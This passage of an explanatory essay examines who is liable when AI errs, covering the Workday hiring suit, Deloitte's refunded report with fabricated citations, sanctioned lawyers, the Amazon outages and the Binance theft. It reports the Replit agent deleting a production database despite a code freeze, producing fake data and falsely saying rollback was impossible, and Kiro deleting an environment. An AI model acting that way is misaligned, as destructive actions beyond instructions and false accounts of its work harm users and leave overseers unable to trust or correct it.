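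Lin's June order also revived claims under California's own discrimination law, including claims by people who live and applied for jobs in other states. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that it was enough for the plaintiffs to allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Lin rejected Workday's argument that its liability as an agent should depend on whether its customers were liable. She relied on a 2023 California Supreme Court ruling that an agent answers directly for what it does on an employer's behalf.

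The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants, without each member having to opt in. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reported the request in September. Workday opposed it on November 10 and asked Lin to break up the age collective. She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. Law360 reported that in January she questioned whether the plaintiffs' lawyers could handle a class action and said they seemed to have been "asleep at the wheel".

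According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues in its November filings that for most of the 15,000 people, there is no evidence that its AI assessed them. It adds that the plaintiffs' own expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it. If that is right, the plaintiffs cannot yet calculate the ratio that an age claim needs. But in 2025 Workday told Lin that it could look up an applicant's Skills Match score if the customer agreed, so some of the missing evidence may be in records that nobody has retrieved.

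The plaintiffs also cannot see Workday's own tests for bias. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. Workday still cites its testing in public, saying in a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups.

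### Workday's reply that its customers decide

Workday's main defence is that it makes no hiring decisions. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, and each chooses which features to turn on, how to configure them and whether to consider the results. Workday points out that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes at the 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features as at nearly 500 that had not.

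That comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections will report rejections from both kinds of employer. A better test would be whether the gap between older and younger applicants is wider at the 112 employers. If the gap is the same at both kinds, the software is probably not the cause.

The argument about control is stronger when a recruiter reads every application. If she ignores the scores, they cannot have caused her decisions. But if 400 people apply and she reads only the 40 that the software ranks highest, she still chooses whom to interview, but the other 360 have lost their chance before anyone reads their applications. Lin has already held that the claim does not require the software to reject anyone automatically, because taking part in the decision can be enough. How much weight employers gave the scores has to be established from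 the evidence.

Workday has also said that its technology looks only at qualifications and not at traits such as race or age. This would help against a claim of intentional discrimination, but not one of disparate impact. For example, an employment gap may count as a weak qualification even when it resulted from an illness.

If Workday persuades the court that employers made the decisions, its customers will be more exposed to liability. An employer can be liable for disparate impact without knowing how the software works, and it cannot avoid that liability by outsourcing the screening. The supplier can still be responsible too, so an applicant may have claims against both companies over the same rejection. The contract between the two companies, including any indemnity, may decide how they share the cost.

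An applicant still has a practical reason to sue the supplier. If Mobley had sued any one of a hundred employers, he would have had a single rejection and little sign of a pattern. The EEOC could investigate employers, and it filed a brief supporting Mobley in 2024, but Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the agency had not brought a lawsuit over an employer's use of AI. In April 2025 President Trump also ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, which leaves most enforcement to private lawsuits.

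### UnitedHealth and payment for nursing care

In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued the insurer UnitedHealth in Minnesota, using different legal grounds from the Workday case. The suit concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. It came from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth owned. The families allege that UnitedHealth used the estimates to stop paying for care that patients' doctors thought was still needed. UnitedHealth says that the program is only a guide and that its medical directors decide on coverage. This resembles Workday's defence, except that the people who are supposed to decide work for UnitedHealth, the defendant.

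Unlike Mobley, the patients had a contract with the company they blame. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of their seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the two based on the contract continue. The insurance documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the families could win by showing that the program made those decisions instead, without proving that it treated any group worse than another. Tunheim did not decide whether the allegations were true, and the case moved on to the exchange of evidence.

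The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and that more than 90% of the denials they challenged were overturned. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to about 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The other 9,980 denials may be wrong less often, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But patients who appeal do get someone to look at the decision again, which a rejected job applicant can rarely expect.

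## Deloitte's refunded report and errors in paid professional work

A client who buys a professional report has a contract with the supplier and can check the finished work line by line, unlike a job applicant rejected by software, who usually has no contract with the software's supplier and cannot see how the software scored her. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm repaid part of its fee for a government report after a law lecturer noticed that some of the sources it cited did not exist.

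### What the government paid for

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework uses an IT system to automatically penalise unemployed people who miss their welfare obligations, for instance by pausing their payments. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to check whether the system followed the law and the department's own policies. Deloitte delivered a statement of assurance in June 2025 and its final report on July 4.

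The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had looked at the footnotes before then. In a July 1 email that the department later released, an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve formatting problems, nine with broken links and three with page numbers. A reader checking for such problems can miss a citation to a book that does not exist, because discovering that requires looking for the book.

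Christopher Rudge, a law lecturer at the University of Sydney, knew some of the scholars Deloitte cited. Patrick reports in *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams Deloitte’s government-funded report written with AI* that Rudge realised the report used colleagues' books to support conclusions that did not fit their work. He contacted the Australian Financial Review, which put his concerns to Deloitte and the department on August 22, seven weeks after delivery.

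Deloitte's report credited the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford with two works she never wrote. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, counted a dozen references to these works and two to a nonexistent report attributed to a Swedish professor. Deloitte's report also cited a real article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney under a false title.

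The most serious error was a false quotation from *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case on "robodebt". That earlier government scheme used automated calculations to demand unlawful debts from welfare recipients. Deloitte quoted "Justice Davis" on who has to prove that a debt exists, citing paragraphs 25 and 26. The judge's name is Davies, her orders contain no such paragraphs, and she never wrote the quoted words. A reader might well have relied on the quotation, since the report examined whether another automated system treated welfare recipients lawfully.

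### How the errors got in

Deloitte explained what had happened in a letter of September 2 to the Department of Finance, which manages the government's panel of approved consultants. The employment department had agreed that Deloitte could use a language model to help analyse the system's code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own AI tool, for what the firm called "publishing related tasks". The team asked the tools to shorten a summary of the *Amato* case and to complete, in a standard style, a source list and draft citations it had supplied.

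A language model asked to complete a citation can fill any gap with something plausible. Some of the errors fit this explanation. The Carney citation had the right author, journal and issue, and the department's checking sheet suggests that Deloitte replaced one invented Burton Crawford book with a real article she had co-written. But filling gaps in citations does not explain why, as Rudge noticed, a source did not support the sentence it was attached to. Either someone had misread the source, or nobody had read it to check that it supported the sentence.

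Deloitte has given two different accounts of its checks. In September it wrote that its staff had reviewed the AI output in line with their training and the firm's policies, and had caught some of the errors but not all. In the firm's October 14 apology (Deloitte, 2025), its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both accounts could be true if somebody read the text but didn't compare it with the sources.

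### Why the department got money back so quickly

On September 8 Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11 immediately. She said the instalment was meant to pay for a final report that met professional quality standards, and that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. Deloitte agreed to repay it without a lawsuit.

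The department had a much easier case than Jake Moffatt had against Air Canada. Deloitte had sold the report under its own name as its independent expert view, so the department didn't have to show that a chatbot's words were the company's. It also didn't need data on thousands of decisions, as the applicants suing Workday do. Looking up a book in a library catalogue was enough to prove the error, without knowing what had happened inside the language model.

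People at Deloitte had also chosen to use the AI and let its output into the report. Employees should have checked the citations, and a partner was responsible for the report. By contrast, if the espresso machine retailer's agent promises a refund by itself, there may be no careless employee for whom the retailer is vicariously liable. Deloitte does not appear to have argued that the software was to blame instead of the firm.

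Deloitte also had commercial reasons to settle. Tadros and Karp report that its contracts with this department had been worth almost A$25 million since 2021. The refund was about 0.4% of that, and a public argument over whether a report citing invented books met the contract's standard could have cost the firm far more.

The people who worked on the report answered to the firm rather than to the client. Media Dragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), a repost of an Australian Financial Review article, cites an unnamed source who said the responsible partner was "retiring" from the partnership. Natalie James, the employment department's secretary, told senators she believed Deloitte had disciplined staff, but she did not know how many. Nothing indicates that the partner or any staff had to pay the government personally.

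### Whether 22% was enough

Deloitte refunded the last instalment, about 22% of the price, rather than an amount based on an estimate of what the errors cost. In their press release *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), the Australian Greens pointed out that Deloitte had kept more than three-quarters of its fee.

If the department had sued for more, it would have had to prove its loss. It could have calculated the cost of the hours its staff spent checking each citation and marking it "Accurate" or "Review required". But if Deloitte's findings about the software were correct, the department had received much of what it paid for. Deloitte's letters also carry a notice that its liability is limited under Australian professional standards legislation, which lets approved professions cap the damages they owe.

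Officials said in December 2025 that the government could still ask for more if an open Department of Finance inquiry found that Deloitte had broken the code of conduct for government suppliers. The department had also written to every federal agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year to ask about the quality of its work. According to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025), the department was reviewing the firm's place on the list of approved suppliers.

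The welfare recipients whose payments the system could stop had the most at stake. They had no contract with Deloitte, so a recipient who lost money because an official relied on a bad recommendation would probably have to challenge the government's decision rather than sue Deloitte.

### Can anyone still rely on the findings?

Deloitte sent the department a corrected report on September 26, after its chief risk officer directed a review. It had changed footnotes, the reference list, the summary of *Amato* and some wording, and it insisted that none of this affected its findings or recommendations. The department agreed and published the new version on October 3. Rudge disagreed, telling Tadros and Karp that readers could not trust the recommendations because an AI had done "the core analysis".

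The answer probably differs between parts of the report. Deloitte found, for example, that the system had undetected defects and poor documentation. Engineers can check such findings against the code, and a false footnote about welfare law does not make the findings wrong. A briefing to the secretary also noted that another report, apparently by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, had raised similar problems with the system's legal basis and traceability. Recommendations that rest on legal scholarship are less secure. If Deloitte could replace a source without changing the conclusion, the conclusion may never have depended much on that source.

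Rudge's criticism goes further than the evidence about the errors. Deloitte says the department had approved the AI that helped with the core analysis, and that the false citations came from different tools used later. An error in a footnote does not show that the code analysis was wrong, though it is a good reason to ask how carefully Deloitte checked the analysis.

Another version replaced the corrected report on February 3, 2026, "to address identified corrections", according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' web page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). The page does not specify the corrections. The framework was due to restart in stages from October 26, 2026, after months of work on its legal safeguards, according to People Matters' *Australia to restart targeted compliance framework from October 2026*.

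### Whether Deloitte had to disclose the AI

Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed the employment department of the "nature and cause" of the errors. Rishniw replied that Deloitte's staff had apologised for badly transcribed citations but had never mentioned generative AI as the cause. She asked the firm to correct its statement in writing.

It is less clear whether the contract required Deloitte to disclose that it used AI for the citations. Rishniw relied on the firm's internal policy, which suggests she had no clear contract term to cite. Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors* explains that the government already had model clauses requiring a buyer's approval for AI, but agencies could choose whether to include them.

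The corrected report still gave readers an incomplete picture. Deloitte wrote in its letter that it had added a note about the approved model used for the code analysis, but did not mention adding one about ChatGPT or MyAssist, the tools it had blamed for the errors. A reader who saw only the methodology section could easily have concluded, as Rudge apparently did, that the approved model had invented the books.

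The government has since changed its paperwork. The Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026) says agencies must now state whether consultants may use AI, and consultants who may use it must describe in their quotes how they plan to use it. Under contract terms set out in an earlier notice from the department, consultants may use only approved AI systems, must check the quality of the output, and must keep detailed records of their AI use.

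These terms would have made Deloitte's position harder to defend, since using an unapproved tool would breach the contract even if every citation were right. They might not have prevented the errors, because Deloitte already had a policy on AI and had trained its staff to check output against the sources. The user guide also warns agencies that refusing to allow AI could make projects slower and more expensive.

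### A second Deloitte report, in Canada

In November 2025 The Independent, a news site in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, reported false citations in another Deloitte report. The province had paid nearly C$1.6 million for the report, a plan to recruit and keep health workers. Some of the papers it cited did not exist, and one citation credited researchers with a paper they had not written together. Deloitte Canada said that it had used AI for a small number of citations, not to write the report, and that it stood by the recommendations.

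This defence is nearly the same as the Australian one and has the same weakness. A government planning how to keep nurses in rural hospitals needs to know what has worked elsewhere, and the cited research is supposed to provide that evidence. The two Deloitte firms are separate legal entities, so the Australian refund gave the Canadian province no claim of its own. Outsiders found both sets of errors by checking the references after publication, which they can't do when a private client keeps a report confidential.

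### Lawyers who file invented cases

Lawyers face stricter consequences for the same mistake. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. A judge can punish a breach directly, without proof that a false citation caused a loss.

In May 2025, in a California lawsuit against the insurer State Farm, a lawyer at the firm Ellis George used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at K&L Gates, who put the material into a brief. Nobody at either firm checked it. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Michael Wilner, a retired judge overseeing the exchange of evidence, wrote that the brief had almost persuaded him before he looked up the cases. He ordered the two firms to pay about $31,000 but did not penalise any lawyer individually. He also denied their client's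 request for evidence, so she too was penalised for her lawyers' mistake.

Two months later Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, did the opposite and sanctioned three lawyers but not their firm, Butler Snow. One of them had added citations from ChatGPT to two motions without checking them, and the other two were colleagues whose names were on the filings. Manasco publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She did not sanction the firm because it had warned its lawyers about AI and had acted reasonably. Good rules may therefore protect a company from this kind of punishment, but not the person who signed. They would be less help against a client's negligence claim, because the firm could still be vicariously liable.

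English judges have been similarly firm. In June 2025 the High Court considered a claim against Qatar National Bank in which 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The client had used AI to do the research, and his solicitor had relied on that research. The court referred the solicitor to his regulator and warned that lawyers who file false material could face contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, a criminal investigation.

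Counts of such cases usually come from a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris. It listed about 500 in early November 2025 and had passed 1,000 by spring 2026. Charlotin includes decisions from around the world in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on material invented by AI. This material includes false quotations as well as nonexistent cases, and many of the people who relied on it had no lawyer.

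The database leaves out errors nobody noticed, errors a lawyer corrected before the judge mentioned them, and cases in which the judge ignored a false citation, so it does not measure how often lawyers file invented citations. Part of the increase may come from judges and opponents checking more often. The recorded penalties range from a warning to fines, payment of the other side's costs and referral to a professional regulator.

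### Auditors who sign in their own names

Auditors check whether a company's accounts give a true and fair view, and investors rely on the result. In Britain, the person who led the audit must sign the report in their own name on the firm's behalf. The profession calls people authorised to do this "responsible individuals". The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates British auditors, says in its guidance on AI that the firm and the responsible individual remain accountable for an audit when AI does part of the work.

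Suppose an AI tool examines 100,000 accounting entries, flags 50 as unusual and misses a false sale of £2 million. The responsible individual would have to show why it was reasonable to rely on the tool for that test, and what else the team did to look for false sales. It would not be enough to say that the tool did not flag the sale. The regulator's 2025 guidance gives a similar invented example of a tool that helps auditors choose which entries to test, and explains what they should record about the tool.

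Under the Companies Act 2006, an individual auditor takes on no extra civil liability by being named, so a company that has lost money will normally sue the firm. But the regulator can fine or ban the individual as well as the firm. That gives the person signing a reason to ask how the tool works before relying on it, even when the firm's insurance would cover a claim.

They need evidence about the tool to answer that question. Alongside its 2025 guidance, the Financial Reporting Council published a review of how the six largest audit firms approve automated tools, including those that use AI. The review found that the firms tested tools before releasing them to staff but generally did not measure whether using them made audits better or worse.

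## Amazon, Replit and errors inside a company's own systems

Many companies now let AI tools change the software that runs their business, and one bad change can delete their records or close their online shop for an afternoon. The company usually bears the first loss itself, so nobody has to prove that the AI spoke for it. The dispute is more often about whether to blame the software or the person who gave it access.

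### Thirteen hours without a spending report

In mid-December 2025, a system run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, went down for 13 hours. The Standard, citing the Financial Times, reported that engineers had let Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the setup in which the system ran.

Amazon replied in a blog post that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on AWS, in only one of the company's 39 regions. Amazon said no customer had asked about it. The company called the event brief but didn't say how long it lasted, and it neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything.

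According to a copy of the newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same access. Such changes normally need a second person's approval, but these engineers did not have to get it. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

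The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving Amazon's AI tools. Amazon told the newspaper that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and in its blog post it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements are consistent with an internal mishap that no customer noticed.

### Millions of lost orders

Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in a single week in March 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). On March 2, shoppers saw the wrong delivery times when they added items to their carts. Business Insider's *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool* reports that this led to nearly 120,000 lost orders and about 1.6 million website errors, and that an internal review named Amazon's AI tool Q as a primary contributor.

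On March 5, a faulty software update stopped Amazon shoppers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts for nearly six hours. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* puts the loss at 6.3 million orders.

Those figures count orders, and Amazon does not appear to have published a figure in dollars. If the average order was worth $40, the lost March 5 orders would come to $252 million. Some of the shoppers probably came back, and if two-thirds of them bought the same things later, the lost sales would be $84 million.

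The evidence that AI caused the six-hour outage is poor, though some headlines blamed it. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved code written by AI. If that incident was the March 2 error, as Business Insider's account suggests, AI contributed to only about 2% of the orders lost in the two outages.

Amazon has an obvious interest in playing down AI's role, and its internal documents complicate its account. A briefing note quoted in Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that one change damaged many systems, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to Roytburg, the pattern went back to the third quarter of 2025, and someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting. Whoever removed it may have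 found it embarrassing or decided that it was wrong. The note shows that people at Amazon suspected a pattern, but not how many outages AI had caused.

Amazon's explanation of the one incident it does connect to AI is also hard to follow. Amazon wrote that the cause was "unrelated to AI", but two paragraphs later it wrote that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. That advice was part of the cause. Amazon may have meant that one engineer's mistake should never have been able to spread so far, since it also blamed its own systems for letting that happen.

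### The reviews Amazon added

After the December outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the live systems customers use. After the March outages, it began a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 critical retail systems. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before putting it into use.

Accounts conflict on whether Amazon made a special rule for AI. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the retail site's technology, wrote that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes, according to *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a copy of another Financial Times article. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, but Wharton's *Developments in Accountable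 AI* presents the senior reviews as fact.

Amazon's denial is compatible with the 90-day reset if the extra reviews applied to every change on those systems, including those made without AI. The denial is harder to reconcile with Treadwell's note. Amazon says the Financial Times has corrected some of its first report, and the company may also have dropped the rule before it took effect.

### Was it user error or AI error?

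Amazon argues that the December outage could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. That is true, because an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment. But permissions only determine what a person or tool can do. How often accidents happen also depends on how often the tool picks a destructive option and how many changes it makes.

Suppose an engineer wrongly deletes a live system once in 100,000 changes, while an AI agent does so once in 20,000 and makes five times as many changes. With the same permissions, the agent would cause 25 times as many accidents. Narrower permissions would prevent the accidents in both cases, but the agent still seems to be part of the cause.

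The reports from December suggest that both causes were necessary. Kiro could not have deleted the environment without the access, and a smaller change would have done no harm. Showing that AI made such accidents more likely would require comparing how often engineers and AI tools with the same access make destructive changes, which Amazon could presumably do from its own records.

"User error" is also a convenient description for Amazon, which sells Kiro to other businesses that could have the same accident. If the cause is always the person who set the permissions, the customer alone is to blame.

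The "user" may also be several people. One engineer ran Kiro, but someone else may have set up the role that gave it so much access, and managers had decided that AI tools would inherit their operators' permissions. Roytburg writes that Amazon had been pushing its engineers to adopt AI tools. An engineer who does so, using the access provided, can fairly dispute that the result was a personal mistake.

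### The database Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, tried out Replit, whose AI agent builds software from requests in ordinary language. The agent deleted his production database even though he had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the code, and had repeatedly told it not to make changes. His directions included "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025).

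In screenshots that Lemkin posted, the agent wrote that this was a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and that it had "panicked". The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page adds that the agent had reportedly produced false test results and fake data. The agent's messages are weak evidence of why it deleted the database, as is any language model's account of its own reasons. A list of the commands it ran and the systems it could reach would be more useful.

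The agent's next error could have made the loss permanent. It told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved version, could not restore the database because the agent had destroyed all the versions. Lemkin found that the rollback did work, according to a post reproduced by LatestLY, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually.

The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that also reverses database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent and paid a programmer $8,000 to rebuild everything, Replit could have argued that he should have read the guide. Lemkin could have answered, much as the tribunal reasoned in the Air Canada case, that he had no reason to trust the guide over the agent.

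Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode that lets the agent plan changes without making them.

Separating the databases is probably the most important of these changes, because an agent without access to the live database cannot delete it, even if it fails to follow instructions. Lemkin's code freeze was a written instruction, which the agent was able to violate.

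The two companies' different responses also make some sense. Amazon said that one of its own engineers had unusually broad access. There is no sign that Lemkin changed a setting to give Replit's agent access to his live data, and Masad's promise of automatic separation suggests that the product allowed that access. One can still criticise Lemkin for trusting a new tool with data he needed, but Replit was in a much better position to prevent the accident.

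### Who bears the loss

Suppose the espresso machine retailer asks a coding agent to clear test data, and the agent deletes the live product catalogue. The shop closes for six hours and loses $30,000 in sales. The retailer bears that loss before anyone has made a claim. It could discipline the engineer who gave the agent access, but that would not recover the money.

The retailer might then try to recover its losses from the supplier. It would say that the agent ignored a clear instruction, and the supplier would say that the retailer should not have given the agent access to the live catalogue. Who has the stronger case depends a good deal on how the agent got that access. The supplier looks responsible if the agent could reach live data by default and the supplier never warned the retailer, but the retailer looks responsible if one of its engineers dismissed a warning and turned the access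 on to save time. The contract may limit what the supplier owes in either case, and insurance may cover part of the rest.

A shopper who found the retailer's shop closed has no contract with it and has lost little, because she can buy the machine elsewhere. A customer who paid the day before is still entitled to her machine, even if the agent deleted the record of her order. Neither gains much by proving that AI was involved.

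Businesses that pay for an online service usually have to claim under a service agreement, which often gives them a credit against their bill when the service is unavailable for too long. If the retailer pays a web host $2,000 a month and a fault at the host takes the shop offline, a 10% credit would be worth $200, whether an engineer or an AI agent caused the fault. If the retailer's own agent took the shop offline while the host's service was working normally, the retailer would probably get no credit.

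The March outages also affected other companies that sell through Amazon's site. Ordoro (2026), which makes software for online merchants, relays reports that some sellers' advertisements kept running while shoppers could not check out. At $1 per click, a seller whose advertisement drew 300 clicks would have spent $300 on people who could not buy anything. The seller would rely on its advertising contract with Amazon to recover that money, and would not have to settle the argument about user error first.

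### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. They had spent months getting into its systems, partly by deceiving employees, and one of Binance's internal AI tools helped them reach more engineers' computers. The tool contributed to the theft because outsiders misused it, not because it made an error on its own.

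In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says of the other steps of the attack, "None of it required a model." He counts an overly broad permission among them. Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) similarly notes that Binance's preliminary report does not establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft by itself. It remains uncertain whether the thieves could have succeeded without the tool.

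A company does not ordinarily adopt a thief's decisions just because the thief used its software, but it may still owe money to the people it serves. Suppose an intruder takes over a retailer's refund agent and diverts fifty $400 refunds to his own account. The retailer has lost $20,000 and still owes the fifty customers their refunds, because paying the intruder did not settle its debts to them. The customers do not have to show that the retailer was careless to get their money.

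If the intruder instead used the agent to copy customers' home addresses, the customers would have no debt to collect and would probably have to prove negligence. They would want to know why an agent that pays refunds could read every address in the database, and whether the retailer had ignored signs of an intrusion.

Such claims can be difficult because courts are often reluctant to make one party pay for a stranger's crime. Law360's *OKCoin Beats $2M Hacker Crypto Theft Suit* reports that a federal judge in California permanently dismissed a proposed class action accusing another exchange, OKCoin, of enabling cryptocurrency thieves. The judge held that OKCoin's alleged lack of certain safeguards did not show it was liable for the losses. The case is a limited guide to Binance's position because the thieves in the OKCoin case broke into the exchange's own systems and withdrew the assets.

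The next day, Binance promised to cover all losses from an emergency fund and its own money, which removed much of the reason to sue. By November 3 it had replaced 98% of the assets and rebuilt the AI tool, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026). The promise appears in Binance's *Security Incident Update*, which ends with a standard line reserving the right to amend or cancel the announcement at any time. A user trying to enforce the promise might therefore have had to argue that it was binding.

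The company may get some of the money back. Makhana Mornings reports that about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted by November 3, but freezing assets is not the same as returning them. The US government is seeking $1.1 billion of the stolen funds, and Marquez (2026) explains in *Binance Hack* that recovering them is complicated.

Segal also raises a problem with holding individual employees responsible. One of the lures was a fake job interview, so an employee who reports it has to admit to looking for another job. Segal has no information that this delayed anyone at Binance, but he advises companies to promise in advance that they will not punish such reports. An engineer whose AI agent has deleted something has a similar reason to keep quiet if the company is likely to call it user error, and delay can make the data harder to recover.

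## Laws and regulators on blaming the AI

Amazon blamed its December outage on a person and defended its AI. Lawmakers have worried more about the opposite excuse, that the AI acted on its own, so nobody at the company is responsible. California and Utah have banned that excuse by statute, and regulators in Britain and the United States have rejected it. The European Union has concentrated on unsafe products and high-risk uses, so its rules do little for a customer who was promised a refund and never received it.

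### California's ban on one defence

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm to the plaintiff. In the espresso machine case, the law would cover the retailer, the supplier that built its agent and the maker of the underlying model.

Legislators were acting early, since *AB 316* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill of that name, found no defendant who had succeeded by blaming the AI. It cited Air Canada's argument about its chatbot as a failed attempt.

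The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed the bill because they feared courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. A company accused of negligence might need that evidence to show it could not have foreseen the harm. Senators later added a clause to protect such evidence. A defendant can still raise any other defence, including one based on causation or foreseeability, and argue that another "person or entity" was at fault.

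The retailer therefore could not deny liability on the grounds that the agent offered the refund by itself. It could argue that the promise did not cause the customer to buy her second machine, because she bought it before she opened the chat. It could also blame the supplier. But it presumably could not ask a jury to assign 40% of the fault to the agent, because the agent is neither a person nor an entity in law.

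Arguing that an AI acted autonomously is close to arguing that its error was unforeseeable. Suppose the retailer tested its agent on 10,000 refund chats without a single wrong approval, and the agent began approving late returns after an update from the supplier. The retailer may not argue that the agent acted on its own, but it may show the jury the test results to prove that it had no reason to expect the error. The jury would hear much the same account with or without the statute, but under the statute it has to decide whether a careful company would have guarded against errors of this kind.

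The customer also still has to prove every part of her claim. If she sues to enforce the promise as a contract, the statute helps her little, because the agent's autonomy was already a weak defense to a contract claim.

### Utah's earlier and narrower rule

Utah acted first, with the Utah Code's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2024), which took effect on May 1, 2024. A year later, the legislature replaced it with a longer chapter, *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under the current text, a company accused of breaking a consumer protection statute cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement, carried out the act or helped with the violation.

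The rule covers only statutes that Utah's Division of Consumer Protection enforces, so it would not help a wholesaler in a dispute over a purchasing agent. It also applies only to AI that simulates human conversation with a consumer and produces unscripted output with little or no human oversight. A chatbot that recites answers an employee wrote in advance, as Air Canada's may have done, is not covered, though a company could hardly argue that such a chatbot acted independently.

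Utah's rule also leaves open whose knowledge counts. The state's main consumer statute lists many deceptive acts that a seller commits only if it acts "knowingly or intentionally". If a retailer's AI agent tells 300 people that a refurbished machine is new, and no employee knows, the retailer cannot blame the AI, but the state may have trouble showing that the retailer knew.

The same chapter requires a business to tell consumers they are dealing with AI if they clearly ask. The division can fine a business up to $2,500 for each violation, so an agent that told forty such consumers it was human could cost the retailer $100,000. A business that labels its AI at the start of a conversation and throughout it is safe from these fines, but the label doesn't protect the business if the agent misstates the refund policy.

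### Britain's comparison with employees

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority says in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that businesses are responsible for an AI agent's actions just as they are for an employee's, even when another company designed or provides the agent. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. For a retailer with a turnover of £50 million, the maximum fine would be £5 million, though one bad chat would not lead to a fine near that size.

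The comparison is compatible with the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that vicarious liability does not cover what an AI system does on its own, because consumer law places duties directly on the business. A retailer that misleads customers about refunds breaks the law itself, whether through a clerk, a web page or an AI agent, and the regulator does not have to find a human wrongdoer. The Taskforce's reasoning still applies to private negligence claims.

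In the regulator's refund example, an agent overlooks a generous returns policy and refuses refunds to customers who qualify. A company is less likely to notice this error than the one in the espresso machine case, because wrong refusals save it money. The regulator advises businesses to have someone with suitable experience review the agent's interactions regularly and to correct its instructions quickly when something is wrong.

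The guidance does not cover business customers, and it does not determine whether an individual customer gets her money. A British customer can normally cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. On day 41, she would depend on the agent's promise, as she would in America. The regulator would have more reason to step in if the returns department repeatedly refused late refunds that the agent had promised.

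### The Federal Trade Commission's hammer

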